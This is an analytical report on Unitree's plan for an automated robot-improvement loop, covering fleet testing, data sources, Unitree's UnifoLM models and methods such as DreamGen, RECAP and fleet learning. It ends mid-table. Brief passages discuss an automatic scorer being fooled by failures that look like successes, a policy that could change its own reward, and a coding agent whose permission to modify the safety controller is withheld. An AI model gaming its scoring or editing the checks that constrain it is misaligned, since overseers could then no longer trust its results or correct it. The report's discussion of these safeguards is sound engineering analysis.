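On 5 November, Wang said that deploying 10,000 robots for testing was "entirely manageable in terms of cost and technology", according to Global Times. In 马's slightly more cautious account, Wang said that it would not be especially difficult for Unitree or cost too much. Neither account gives a price, a date or a robot model. Wang may not have meant only humanoids, although in September he had spoken of training thousands of them.

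Building ten thousand humanoids is plausible. That would be nearly twice what Unitree delivered in 2025, but the industry has grown quickly since then. The Chinese company AgiBot reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). 马 reports that China made more than 40,000 in the first half of the year.

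A fleet of 10,000 robots would largely solve the problem of small samples. Testing 50 versions 900 times each requires 45,000 trials. At ScaleEvals' pace, one station would need 82 days to run them, while the fleet would need about 12 minutes. Luck would still affect the scores, but much less. If all 50 versions truly succeeded 80% of the time, the best would typically score about 83%, instead of the 95% or more typical with small samples.

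The fleet could also provide variety, if Unitree spread it out. Repeated trials with one robot in one room tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of trials in different places. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per robot and ρ measures how alike trials on the same robot are. With ρ at a modest 0.05, 900 trials on nine robots are worth about 150 independent ones, whereas 900 robots with one trial each give the full 900. This matters for Wang's goal of a robot that works in about 80% of unfamiliar places. Ten thousand robots in identical booths would measure success in that booth very precisely and say almost nothing about anyone's kitchen.

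Resets would take a lot of human work. AutoEval needed a person three times per station per day, so 10,000 stations would need help 30,000 times a day, or about 21 times a minute. At ScaleEvals' rate of five minutes of human work per 100 trials, the whole fleet running at full pace would need about 190 people on duty at any moment. Both rates come from robot arms on tables. Humanoids that fall, drop boxes and walk out of their test areas would need more help, and some would need repairs, like the two G1s that broke during the ASAP recordings.

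Using more robots would not correct the scorer's errors either. Suppose a scorer passes 94.5% of real successes and 10% of ordinary failures, which is close to the ScaleEvals grader's record on single questions. A version that really succeeds 85% of the time would score about 82%. A version that succeeds only 75% of the time, but 60% of whose failures look like successes on camera, would score about 86%. With 20 trials of each version, the loop might choose the better one by luck, but with thousands it would almost always choose the worse one.

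Wang's claim is therefore reasonable as a statement about manufacturing, and such a fleet would give Unitree a real advantage over research groups with eight stations. But Unitree would do better to start with a smaller fleet. A few hundred robots in varied rooms, with people checking a sample of the scores, could show whether the resets and the scorer work before Unitree uses them on 10,000 robots.

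### Approval before new code runs near people

It makes more sense for people to approve the conditions under which control programs may run than to approve each program, because no engineer can carefully read 50 new programs a day and approving each with a click adds little safety. Inside a fenced area with nobody present, any program that passes the automatic checks could run within fixed limits. A named person should approve a program before it runs outside that area.

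That approval should cover the exact version of the policy and controller, the limits on force and speed, and how the robot stops. It should also state where the robot may work, what it may carry and who may be nearby. A change to any of these should require a new approval, and so should a change to the scorer, because the test results depend on it. The approver needs the results of the retest and recordings of the worst attempts, because a policy that succeeds 95% of the time may still be unacceptable if it swings an arm at head height when it fails.

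Existing safety standards support this approach, but they only partly fit humanoids. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and requires a risk assessment of the robot's task and surroundings as well as the machine itself. New code that changes how the robot moves can therefore invalidate an earlier assessment. The usual last resort in an industrial workplace is an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, which can make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

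The controller that safely stops Unitree's robots should therefore change much less often than the policies the loop produces. Engineers should test it separately, including with the robot holding a box close enough to a human dummy to hit it in a fall. The coding agent should not have permission to modify the controller.

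## The data the loop would learn from

A coding agent can write training code quickly, but training for most tasks with objects also requires examples. In 陈's transcript of the August 2026 speech, Wang said that most of the pretraining data should be huge amounts of human or internet data, and that some has to come from physical robots. He considers both essential. He said human data might be the larger or more important part, but robot data fits the model to the physical world.

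A year earlier, he had instead told the 2025 World Robot Conference that "the issue isn't data but models," according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). He complained that the industry cared too much about data quality and too little about model design. The two positions are compatible, because a model that can learn from videos of people needs fewer recordings from robots.

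One set of tests suggests why he wants both kinds of data. 财经网's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026) reports that Robocurve, an independent testing platform, had general-purpose models control a real robot arm. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 10% of the time at fitting a puzzle piece into its slot. Broad training seems to be enough to get the movement roughly right, but a tight fit depends on how the particular arm behaves.

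Researchers have also trained a humanoid model in the order Wang recommends, first on about 800 hours of first-person human video and then on 30 hours of robot recordings. It outperformed models pretrained on more than ten times as much data.

### What each source teaches and costs

| Source | What it teaches | What it lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | How people use objects, in many places | Robot commands, forces, the robot's own body | Converting human movement into robot movement |
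| Teleoperation | Which command fits which camera image on this robot | Variety | Operators' time, wear on robots |
| Physics simulation | Balance and movement | Accurate contact, soft objects, ordinary clutter | Computing, building the scenes |
| Robot trials | What the current policy gets wrong | Often, a correct example to copy | Resets, scoring, repairs |
| Generated video | New tasks and rooms, seen from this robot | Reliable physics, recorded commands | Computing, checking the results |

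Video of people is plentiful, but *Unified World Models* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, points out that such video lacks action labels. A clip of someone picking up a bottle shows the path of the hand but not how hard the fingers press, and it contains no motor commands for a policy to copy. The person's arm also has different proportions from the robot's.

One solution is to convert the person's movements into movements the robot can make. The Chinese company 深度机智 does this for its PhysBrain 1.5 model, using panoramic footage of people's daily activities, according to 电科技's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026). *UniT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project led by XPENG Robotics, instead translates human and humanoid movements into one shared set of tokens, the discrete units that language models process. A policy learns to predict these tokens, so it can learn from either kind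 of recording. The researchers report that a humanoid could then do tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations.

Teleoperation avoids the translation problem because the recording comes from the robot itself, but it is slow. 电科技 notes that an hour of steering yields less than an hour of usable data once someone has removed the failures and labelled the rest. Unitree's newest model for handling objects used about 2,500 hours of robot data, which would take ten operators about three months if each got four usable hours from a working day. Xiaomi's 2026 model, which *UniWAM* (2026) cites, used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, which would take a hundred operators a year at the same rate.

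Companies can't easily pool their training data. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) explains that robots need images, language, touch and spatial data together, and that hardware and software are not very standardised. Chinese companies therefore get their data in different ways. AgiBot builds facilities where robots generate training data in different settings, while Galbot prefers synthetic data, such as simulated grasps. MERICS describes Unitree as training complex movements in simulation.

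That is a fair description of how Unitree teaches movement, but the company also has a platform for recording demonstrations. According to the trade fair Hannover Messe, the platform can collect data around the clock, takes 60 samples a second and keeps the teleoperation delay under 100 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second can travel almost 5 centimetres in that time, so operators have to slow down near objects. A policy that copies them will probably be slow there too.

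### Unitree's models and datasets

Unitree publishes its models for handling objects under the name UnifoLM. They began as two lines, one based on world models and one on VLAs, and the newest release combines them.

| Model | Release | Robot data | Unitree's demonstration on robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 | September 2025 | The Open-X collection and five Unitree datasets | Videos of actions beside the model's predictions |
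| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | January 2026 | About 340 hours | 12 kinds of task with one policy |
| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | September 2026 | About 2,500 hours | 64 tasks with one model |

Wang has given conflicting dates for the start of the world-model work. In 陈's transcript, he says Unitree began building a world model based on video generation in early 2020, found the results disappointing by the end of that year, put the work aside and returned to it in earnest in 2025. But in the 2025 speech that Geopolitechs translated, he says Unitree experimented with such a model "last year", meaning 2024, by generating a video of a robot doing a task and using the video to control a real robot.

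The "2020" in the transcript is probably a mistake for 2024, which would fit with a start early that year, disappointment by December and a new effort in 2025. Unitree also only began developing humanoids in 2023, and video generation was primitive in 2020. The company may have run an early, unrelated experiment, but it published no world model before September 2025.

**UnifoLM-WMA-0** is that first published model. According to Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), the company took a video generator and trained it further on Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings, so that it could turn an image and an instruction into a video of a robot following the instruction. Unitree then trained the model on five of its own datasets to follow a given series of robot actions. In decision mode, the model's predictions help a connected network choose the next action. In simulation mode, the model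 generates what the camera would see given the robot's actions. Unitree shows the generated clips beside the original recordings but gives no success rates.

**UnifoLM-VLA-0** starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* describes further training on object detection, spatial reasoning and breaking tasks into steps. The team then cleaned public robot datasets and kept about 340 hours. The model learned to predict several actions at a time, as well as forward dynamics (what follows from an action) and inverse dynamics (which action led from one state to the next).

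It averaged 98.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, compared with 97.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and 96.9% for π0.5. The other models' figures come from published results, so small differences mean little. High LIBERO scores are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions, such as the moved camera in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. Unitree says one policy reliably completes all 12 kinds of task on a physical G1, even when people disturb the robot.

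A related model followed in July. *宇树科技发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型* (王, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a robot tidied cushions and clothes, opened a drawer and took out a box of medicine.

The 6-billion-parameter model **UnifoLM-WLA-1.0** predicts changes in the scene without generating the whole future image. When a robot folds a towel, only the robot, the towel and the part of the table that the towel uncovers change. During training, software compares images from before and after a movement, finds the regions that changed and compresses them into a fixed number of tokens. The model learns to predict those tokens from the current image and either the instruction or the planned action. This takes less computing than generating complete video, most of which would be unchanged background.

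It also converts movement into tokens, with separate sets for the position of the hand or gripper, the finger joints and the lower body. The method, residual vector quantisation, approximates a movement x as

x ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

where c₁ is the closest entry in a first table of stored patterns, c₂ is the closest match to the remaining error in a second table, and so on. With four tables of 256 entries each, a model would store only 1,024 patterns but could combine them in about 4.3 billion ways. Some rounding error always remains, which matters in the last few millimetres of a grasp. Unitree's final network therefore outputs continuous commands instead of reading them straight from the tables.

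Of the 64 tasks, 54 are done on a tabletop and 10 use the whole body, such as making a bed and taking out rubbish. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) treats this range as proof of strong generalisation, but a robot can do 64 tasks it trained on and still fail at a new one. The count also doesn't show how often the robot succeeds at each task. 电科技 points out that all the tests used Unitree's own G1, so they don't show whether the model works on another company's robot.

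Unitree's best comparative results are for UnifoLM-ER-1, the part of the system that interprets images. It learned from more than 5 million examples of spatial reasoning and led the other open models on 7 of 16 benchmarks. On one benchmark, which involves choosing where to place an object, it scored 82, against 69 for GPT-6 Astra. The scores come from technical reports, papers and Unitree's own tests. They are good evidence that the model can locate a suitable spot on a shelf, but they don't measure whether the robot can put a plate there.

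凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) reported on 10 September that Unitree had fully opened its newest model, WLA-1.0. Four days later, according to 电科技, outsiders could download the image-interpreting model, the main network and some datasets, but the base weights of WLA-1.0 and the code for adapting it to new tasks were still listed as future releases. The licence given on Unitree's download page for the base model of VLA-0 rules out commercial use.

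The datasets may be more useful to other researchers than the models. By May 2026, Unitree had put 64 of them on the sharing platform Hugging Face, including recordings of a G1 making a bed, loading a dishwasher and putting drinks in a fridge. One dataset, of a robot putting clothes into a washing machine, has about 486,000 rows. If each row is one moment and the robot recorded 30 a second, the dataset covers about four and a half hours. *VioLA* (2026), a paper on teaching humanoids from human data, cites Unitree's whole-body collection.

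A larger set, HIW-500, contains more than 500 hours of people steering G1s through household work in real homes. Unitree released it with Hugging Face and the data project BitRobot, under a licence that allows commercial use with credit. It was part of the training data for WLA-1.0. Unitree collected most of its tidying data in a single meeting room, so HIW-500's recordings from many homes are much closer to what a robot needs for unfamiliar rooms.

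### DreamGen: making demonstrations from video

A world model can increase the amount of robot data without more teleoperation. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, did this with a team from Nvidia and several universities, in four steps:

1. They trained an existing video generator further on recordings of the target robot, so that it learned how the robot's body moves.
2. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
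3. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, looked at pairs of images from the video and estimated the actions that would lead from one to the other.
4. They trained a policy on the videos and the estimated actions as if these were demonstrations.

The third step supplies the labels that ordinary video lacks. This works because the generated robot has the same body as the real one, and the second network has learned from real recordings how that body's commands correspond to its movements. The videos contain no joint readings, so the team filled those inputs with zeros.

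First they added generated videos to tasks that already had a few real demonstrations, usually between 10 and 13. Compared with training on those demonstrations alone, this raised the average success rate from 37% to 46.4% on four tasks with a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on three with an industrial-style arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two with a cheap small arm. Some of the tasks, such as folding towels and wiping up liquid, are very hard to simulate with physics software. The results show that generated videos help when real data is scarce, but not that they are as good as another 90 real demonstrations.

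More surprisingly, generated videos improved the humanoid's success at actions for which it had no demonstrations. The video generator had been trained on 2,884 recordings of the robot picking things up and putting them down, all in one environment. Because it had previously learned from internet video, it could also generate videos of the robot watering flowers or opening a laptop. The team made 50 videos for each of 14 new actions and trained a policy only on those. That policy succeeded 43.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the real recordings. In new environments, the rates were 28.5% and zero.

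These averages combine very different results. The robot hit a keyboard correctly 90% of the time but closed a lunchbox only 10% of the time. Some tasks also gave partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task. Even so, this is the best evidence here for Wang's recipe, since the robot learned the general idea of the action from internet video and how to do it with its own body from a modest set of robot recordings.

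In simulation, Jang and colleagues increased the generated data to as much as 333 times the original human demonstrations. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of videos:

s(n) ≈ a + b log₂ n

where s is the success rate, n is the number of generated videos, and a and b are constants. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount, b. Going from 10,000 videos to 20,000 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200 did. Policies trained on generated videos alone reached 20.6% across 24 tasks, so the real demonstrations still mattered.

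People also did more of the work than the four steps suggest. They photographed the starting scenes, moved the objects between photographs and thought up the instructions for new actions. A coding agent could write the instructions and run the training, and the team hopes that image-editing models can eventually vary the scenes. This might be a better use of the agent in Unitree's loop than rewriting a reward function, because it would directly address the shortage of examples.

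### Testing a policy inside a prediction

WMA-0's simulation mode suggests that a policy could also run inside the world model. The policy receives a camera image and chooses its next few actions. The world model generates the images that should follow, the policy responds to those, and the cycle continues until the task ends. A vision-language model can then judge the last image. Because the process is simulated, nobody has to reset a table between attempts and there is no risk of breaking a robot.

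A world model learns from video how objects such as towels and bags tend to move. Unlike a physics simulator, it doesn't need measurements of every object's shape and stiffness. A loop could use a world model to discard hopeless versions of a policy before any physical test. WLA-1.0 is less suitable because it predicts only the regions of the image that change, and a policy that expects complete camera images cannot run on those alone.

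The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center takes the idea further in WoW, which it developed with Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. CGTN's *China-developed self-evolving AI enables robots to think like humans* (2025) calls it the first "self-evolving" world model of its kind and says it enables robots to "imagine, verify and self-correct". The developers' paper describes a video model with 14 billion parameters that learned from 2 million recordings of robots. A vision-language model checks each generated video and rewrites the instruction if the physics looks wrong. Another network converts the improved video into robot actions.

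WoW and Unitree's loop both generate something, judge it and try again. WoW rewrites a prompt to improve the plan for one task, while Unitree wants to rewrite the program that trains or controls the robot, using scores from physical tests. Testing on a real robot is important because a world model and its judge may both treat the same impossible movement as possible.

Suppose a generated video shows the gripper passing 2 centimetres to the side of a bottle, but the bottle rises anyway. The inverse dynamics model estimates the arm movement correctly. The policy then learns that movement from an apparently successful demonstration and misses the bottle. More videos with the same fault will make it miss more consistently.

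In a long test, small errors also build up, as they do when a physics simulator replays a long recording. If the model adds an error of 1 millimetre at every step and existing errors grow by 10%, the total after n steps is

eₙ = (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1 millimetres

This gives an error of about 16 millimetres after 10 steps, 57 after 20 and 164 after 30. The video may look realistic throughout even though the cup is in the wrong place. Restarting from a real camera image every few steps keeps the error small, but the test then covers only short pieces of a task.

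The recordings used to train a world model can also bias it. Demonstration datasets contain mostly successes, because people remove the failures. A model trained on few examples of a cup slipping may predict that a poor grip will hold, and so make bad policies look good in testing. A company that wants to test policies in a world model should therefore keep its failed robot trials, even though they are poor examples for a robot to copy.

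Jang and colleagues check generated videos for whether the robot follows the instruction and whether its movement obeys physics. They compared eight video models and found that higher scores correlated with better policies. The scores can help an engineer, or an agent, choose a video model with little effort. They don't replace the physical test, because a video can pass both checks and still show a movement that is off by the width of a finger.

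### How much a fleet would send back

Wang expects the supply of data to grow as Unitree deploys more robots. 徐 and 刘 report that Unitree has built more than 10,000 G1s since May 2024, and Qianlong reports that Wang put the figure at between 10,000 and 20,000. Both figures count robots built, so they don't show how many are switched on or how many send useful recordings to Unitree.

For imitation learning, a recording needs camera images, joint readings and commands from the same moments, along with the instruction the robot was given and whether it succeeded. Most G1s probably produce little of this data for Unitree. Most of the company's humanoid revenue comes from research and education, and universities own the data from their experiments. Robots that dance at trade fairs don't handle objects, and repeated performances add almost no new information.

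Unitree plans to collect data from robots in use. Notebookcheck's *Beyond kung fu*, describing the company's share filing, says the planned general-purpose model would connect cloud training, computing on or near the robot, and real-world data collection. 财经网 also describes this cycle as a company plan and calls the last part "online data collection". Neither account explains which robots would take part, what they would record or how customers would consent.

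G1s already send some information back. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 they examined sent detailed data about its state to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the user. This is a privacy problem, but it isn't evidence that Unitree has a large training set. A controller that runs 50 times a second issues 15,000 commands between messages. To learn a task from a customer's robot, Unitree would need far more frequent data and some record of the task the robot was attempting. Customers may well refuse to share video of their homes, even if they tolerate status reports.

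If enough of them agreed, the effect could be large. Suppose 5% of 10,000 robots returned recordings, each worked two hours a day, and a tenth of the material was clean, labelled and new. That would give

10,000 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.1 = 100 hours a day

and would match the 2,500 hours behind WLA-1.0 in 25 days. Wang is therefore right that a fleet could collect data faster than a team of operators, even if few owners took part. The numbers are invented, though, and the 5% is the one that Unitree can least take for granted.

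The kind of data would also change, because a robot working alone records what its own policy does, including its mistakes. Copying its successes mostly teaches it to do what it already does, so Unitree would need methods for learning from the robot's own trials, or people who take over and show the correct movement. Fleet data is most useful when it contains situations the engineers did not think of, such as a cupboard door that opens the wrong way.

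Unitree has better places to start collecting data than its customers' homes. It has worked with car factories since 2024 and tests robots in its own factories. Its partner programme, which began in September 2026, had attracted more than 200 projects by late October. Qianlong carries an account from an employee of one partner, who said Unitree provided free robots and set tasks such as sorting parcels, loading machines and spraying. Qianlong doesn't mention any data sharing, but Unitree could make it a condition of the free robots.

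The 10,000 robots that Wang has talked about using for tests would avoid the problem of consent if they stayed on Unitree's premises. Unitree would own the recordings, know which task each one showed and have a score for each attempt. Its operators could also redo the most informative failed attempts by teleoperation to produce demonstrations.

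## Other ways robots improve from experience

A robot can improve its policy from its own attempts without anyone rewriting the training code. Engineers choose a learning method once, the robots practise a task, and the method uses their successes and failures to improve the policy. The robots then practise again with the improved policy. Several groups have measured how well this works on physical robots, but Unitree has not yet done so for its own loop.

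Practice can take a robot beyond what it learned from people. A policy that copies an operator rarely does better than the operator, and it learns little about recovering from its own mistakes because demonstrations contain few such mistakes. *RoboCat* (2023) was an early attempt to address this. The model practised a task, and its developers added the recordings to its training data and trained a new version. In one comparison, this worked better on all four tasks than adding only the human demonstrations. Later methods also estimate which actions helped and which did harm.

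### RECAP: sorting actions into better and worse

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has a newer VLA called π∗0.6 that learns from successes, failures and human corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call their method RECAP. It has three steps, which a team can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
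2. A second neural network learns to estimate how well an attempt is going from the camera images and the instruction.
3. The policy trains on all the recordings, with a label on each action that marks it as better or worse than expected.

The second network is a value function, V, which predicts the total reward still to come. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the only other reward is a large penalty if the attempt fails. V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left when an attempt is going well, and it falls if, for example, the robot drops the shirt it is folding.

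To judge an action, RECAP compares what happened with what V predicted. The difference is the advantage:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, oₜ is what the robot observes then, and n is the number of steps over which the method judges the action. Suppose V is −100 and the robot spends the next 50 steps straightening a sleeve. If V is −30 afterwards, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the sleeve slips and V is −90, the advantage is −40. (The real system scales V to lie between −1 and 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

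The policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the others. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions, good and bad, given the images, the instruction and this label. After training, the robot runs with the label set to positive, which makes the better actions more likely.

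An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. In a certain position, the robot has gripped the shirt by the sleeve 40% of the time and by the collar 60% of the time. Of the sleeve grips, 70% turned out better than expected, compared with 20% of the collar grips. Among the actions with a positive label, the share of sleeve grips is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.70

With the label on, the policy would choose the sleeve 70% of the time instead of 40%. It could not choose the hem, because no recording contains that grip. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots find new solutions only through chance variation or when an operator steps in.

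The team tested the method on a pair of fixed arms with simple grippers. The arms folded laundry, made double espressos on a commercial machine, and built, labelled and stacked cardboard boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. For boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The paper does not convert these attempts to hours. If no attempt exceeded the limits of 200 seconds per garment and 10 minutes per box, the totals would be at most about 33 robot-hours for garments and 320 for boxes.

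The starting policy had already trained on demonstrations of the same task. The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult garments per hour, with about half the failures. The T-shirt policy succeeded most of the time from the start, but its output per hour still rose by 50%. In a stricter test, the shirt had to end up with its collar facing upwards, which the starting policy often got wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%, again without corrections or new demonstrations.

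In box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round before doubling by the second. A loop that kept only the fastest version would have discarded the first round's policy, even though it was more reliable and led to a much better one. Unitree plans to keep the versions that do well, so which ones it keeps will depend on how it measures performance.

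People still labelled the attempts, reset the scenes and made the corrections. They also judged several aspects of each attempt's quality for the reported success rates. Automatic resets and scoring like AutoEval's could replace some of this work, and Amin and colleagues list such automation as a direction for improvement.

Corrections are harder to make on a humanoid. The operator has to take control of the whole body and both hands, often when the attempt has nearly failed, and the correction may be clumsy. RECAP would still treat it as a good example. *ROVE* (2026) addresses this by training a value function on recordings of mixed quality, including some from other types of robot, and using it to decide what the policy should learn. On precise, contact-heavy tasks with a physical humanoid, it did better than the other methods tested for learning from experience, and kept improving over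 several rounds of attempts and corrections. It is the most direct evidence here that this type of practice can work on the kind of robot Unitree makes.

### Counting the steps that remain

RECAP depends on people to say which attempts succeeded. Google DeepMind's *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for these human judgments. The method starts with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trains it on demonstrations to predict the operator's next action and how many steps remain until the robot reaches the goal. The step predictions need no extra labelling, since the remaining steps can be counted to the end of each recording.

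During practice, the predicted count becomes the reward:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

where d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from the observation o to the goal g. If the count falls from 40 to 38, the robot earns 2 points. If it then knocks the block away and the count jumps to 60, it loses 22. The attempt counts as a success once d drops below a very small number.

Added up over an attempt, all the intermediate counts cancel out, and the total is

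d(o₀, g) − d(o_T, g)

where o₀ is the first observation and o_T the last. Pushing a block back and forth therefore earns nothing overall, unlike standing still in the earlier walking example. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the training gives later rewards less weight.

The model's predictions can respond to small visual changes. In a simulated task in which one gripper holds a socket and the other inserts a peg, its estimate changed as soon as the socket began to slip, although the slip was barely visible on just one camera. When there were few demonstrations, practice brought no meaningful improvement unless the scoring model had been pretrained on images and text from the web.

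A frozen copy of the model does the scoring while another copy practises, so the policy cannot change its own reward, but the reward can still be wrong. In the insertion task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a bonus based on the simulator's record. A physical robot would need a sensor to detect this. The scores could also be wrong in the way that Luo and colleagues found with Robometer, especially with objects that look unlike those in the demonstrations.

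The physical robots had to push coloured blocks around a board, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". Each experiment lasted about 20 hours on three or four stations, or 60 to 80 robot-hours. The success rate rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%. One person looked after all the stations, whereas teleoperation would have needed one operator per robot. That person only had to put back fallen blocks and shuffle any board that hadn't been shuffled for five minutes.

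Practice was also a much better use of robot time than recording more demonstrations. In simulation, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, whereas eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On the physical robots, a policy trained on a fifth of the demonstrations and then improved through practice did far better than one trained on four-fifths of them without practice.

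The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the scoring model had seen in the robot data. A banana tends to spin when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours on two stations, the robots had learned to push it in the middle or at the tips, and success had risen from 63% to 85%. This only partly answers Wang's worry about unfamiliar objects, because the robots improved by practising with the banana, and a household robot would have to manage reasonably well the first time.

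Ghasemipour and colleagues also explain why they did not have a language model write the reward, as Eureka does. They note that Eureka needs repeated training runs and a separate test of success, and that a written formula depends on quantities such as an object's exact position, which are hard to measure outside a simulator. Unitree would train in simulation, where positions are known and repeated runs are practical, but it would still need the test of success.

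### One policy for a whole fleet

Robots that share a policy can also share their experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case of 2026, in which researchers from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI trained policies with up to 96 of AgiBot's two-armed robots. The robots practised at a test site rather than on customers' premises.

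The robots send every attempt to a data centre, where an operator's label marks it as a success or a failure. The policy only ever copies actions from successes, but the failures determine which successes it copies most. For each failure, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for the most similar moments. It measures the difference as

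c = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖

where M is the number of frames in the failed clip, zᵢ is a compressed description of the camera images and joint angles in frame i, and z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ describes the matching frame in the successful attempt. The matching allows for a success in which the same movement took up to twice as long. The system then trains more often on the ten or so closest matches, extended by a second on either side.

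If one robot lets a charging plug slip, for example, the policy gets extra training on how other robots handled the plug from nearly the same position. The method depends on this selection. With 16 robots packing phones into boxes, it improved the starting policy from 79.2% to 86.7%, but copying successes at random lowered the result to 64.2%.

For each of the five tasks, the team tested the final policy in 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied any training data.

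| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Practice without corrections raised the average from 81.0% to 97.3%. Six people who steered the robots by teleoperation averaged nearly 17 points less than the final policies. But the starting policies already included a lot of human help. Training on demonstrations alone had given an average of 36.3%, and operators had then raised it to 81.0% by taking over whenever a robot went wrong. Those corrections account for nearly three-quarters of the total improvement, and the later practice may have needed a fairly good policy to start from.

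The 96-robot run lasted one working day. The robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. Something broke or disconnected on 22 of the robots, but the others carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if the software had made every robot wait for the slowest one before each update.

Operators still had to reset and label every attempt, about 24 a minute. If resetting and labeling each one took half a minute, the work would have kept 12 people busy all day. At the same fault rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots would have about 450 faults an hour. Most would be computer or network problems that software can often fix, but nearly a third would involve the hardware. These robots stand on wheeled bases, whereas humanoids would also fall.

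More robots generally meant better policies. For phone packing, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. With only eight, practice made the policy worse, both for phone packing and for the stool. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough different successes to match its failures. Each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more robots from that of more attempts. *SOP* (2026), an earlier fleet system, tested one, two and four robots and found that the time to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion to their number. Its final policies were also better with more robots, perhaps because they had not adapted to the quirks of one workstation.

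These fleet policies were all specialists. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), again with AgiBot, trained a single policy on eight tasks at once. (The first author, Yi Wang, is not Unitree's founder, and AgiBot's G1 is a wheeled robot unrelated to Unitree's G1.) Sixteen robots restocked shelves and fridges, packed shoes, and made tea, juice and cocktails. As in RECAP, a value function estimates how an attempt is going, but this one predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single number. That change raised the average score on the four longest tasks from 0.78 to 0.91.

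After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Training on stored recordings, including failures and deliberate exploration of mistakes, had already raised the score to 0.88 before the four hours began. For long tasks such as making cocktails, the score gives partial credit for each step, so 0.95 is not the share of attempts that fully succeeded. People took over when a robot needed help, and they scored the tests. The method does not explicitly model safety, according to the paper.

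Both fleet studies report that their methods outperformed RECAP, but neither comparison is enough to determine which method is best. The researchers built their own versions of RECAP on different models, and Yu and colleagues trained theirs for only one round. The main speed gain in Amin and colleagues' own box-assembly policy came after the second round.

A shared policy may be harder to train if the robots differ. In one test in *STRIDE*, a single policy controlled both a simulated G1 and a Booster T1, another humanoid. The G1 took about an hour to learn to walk, instead of 13 minutes with its own policy, and the T1 had not learned to walk by the end of training. The policy had to infer which robot it was controlling, and including the robot's type in its input might help. Unitree would also have to decide whether to include the type if it pooled recordings from the G1 and the larger H2.

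### How these designs compare with Unitree's plan

The gains in this table come from different tasks and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The Unitree entry is based on 陈's account of the August speech.

| Design | What changes | Who chooses the task | Where the score comes from | Measured gain | Human work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | The policy and its value function | People | Human labels, which train the value function | About half the failures on the two hardest tasks | Labels, corrections, resets |
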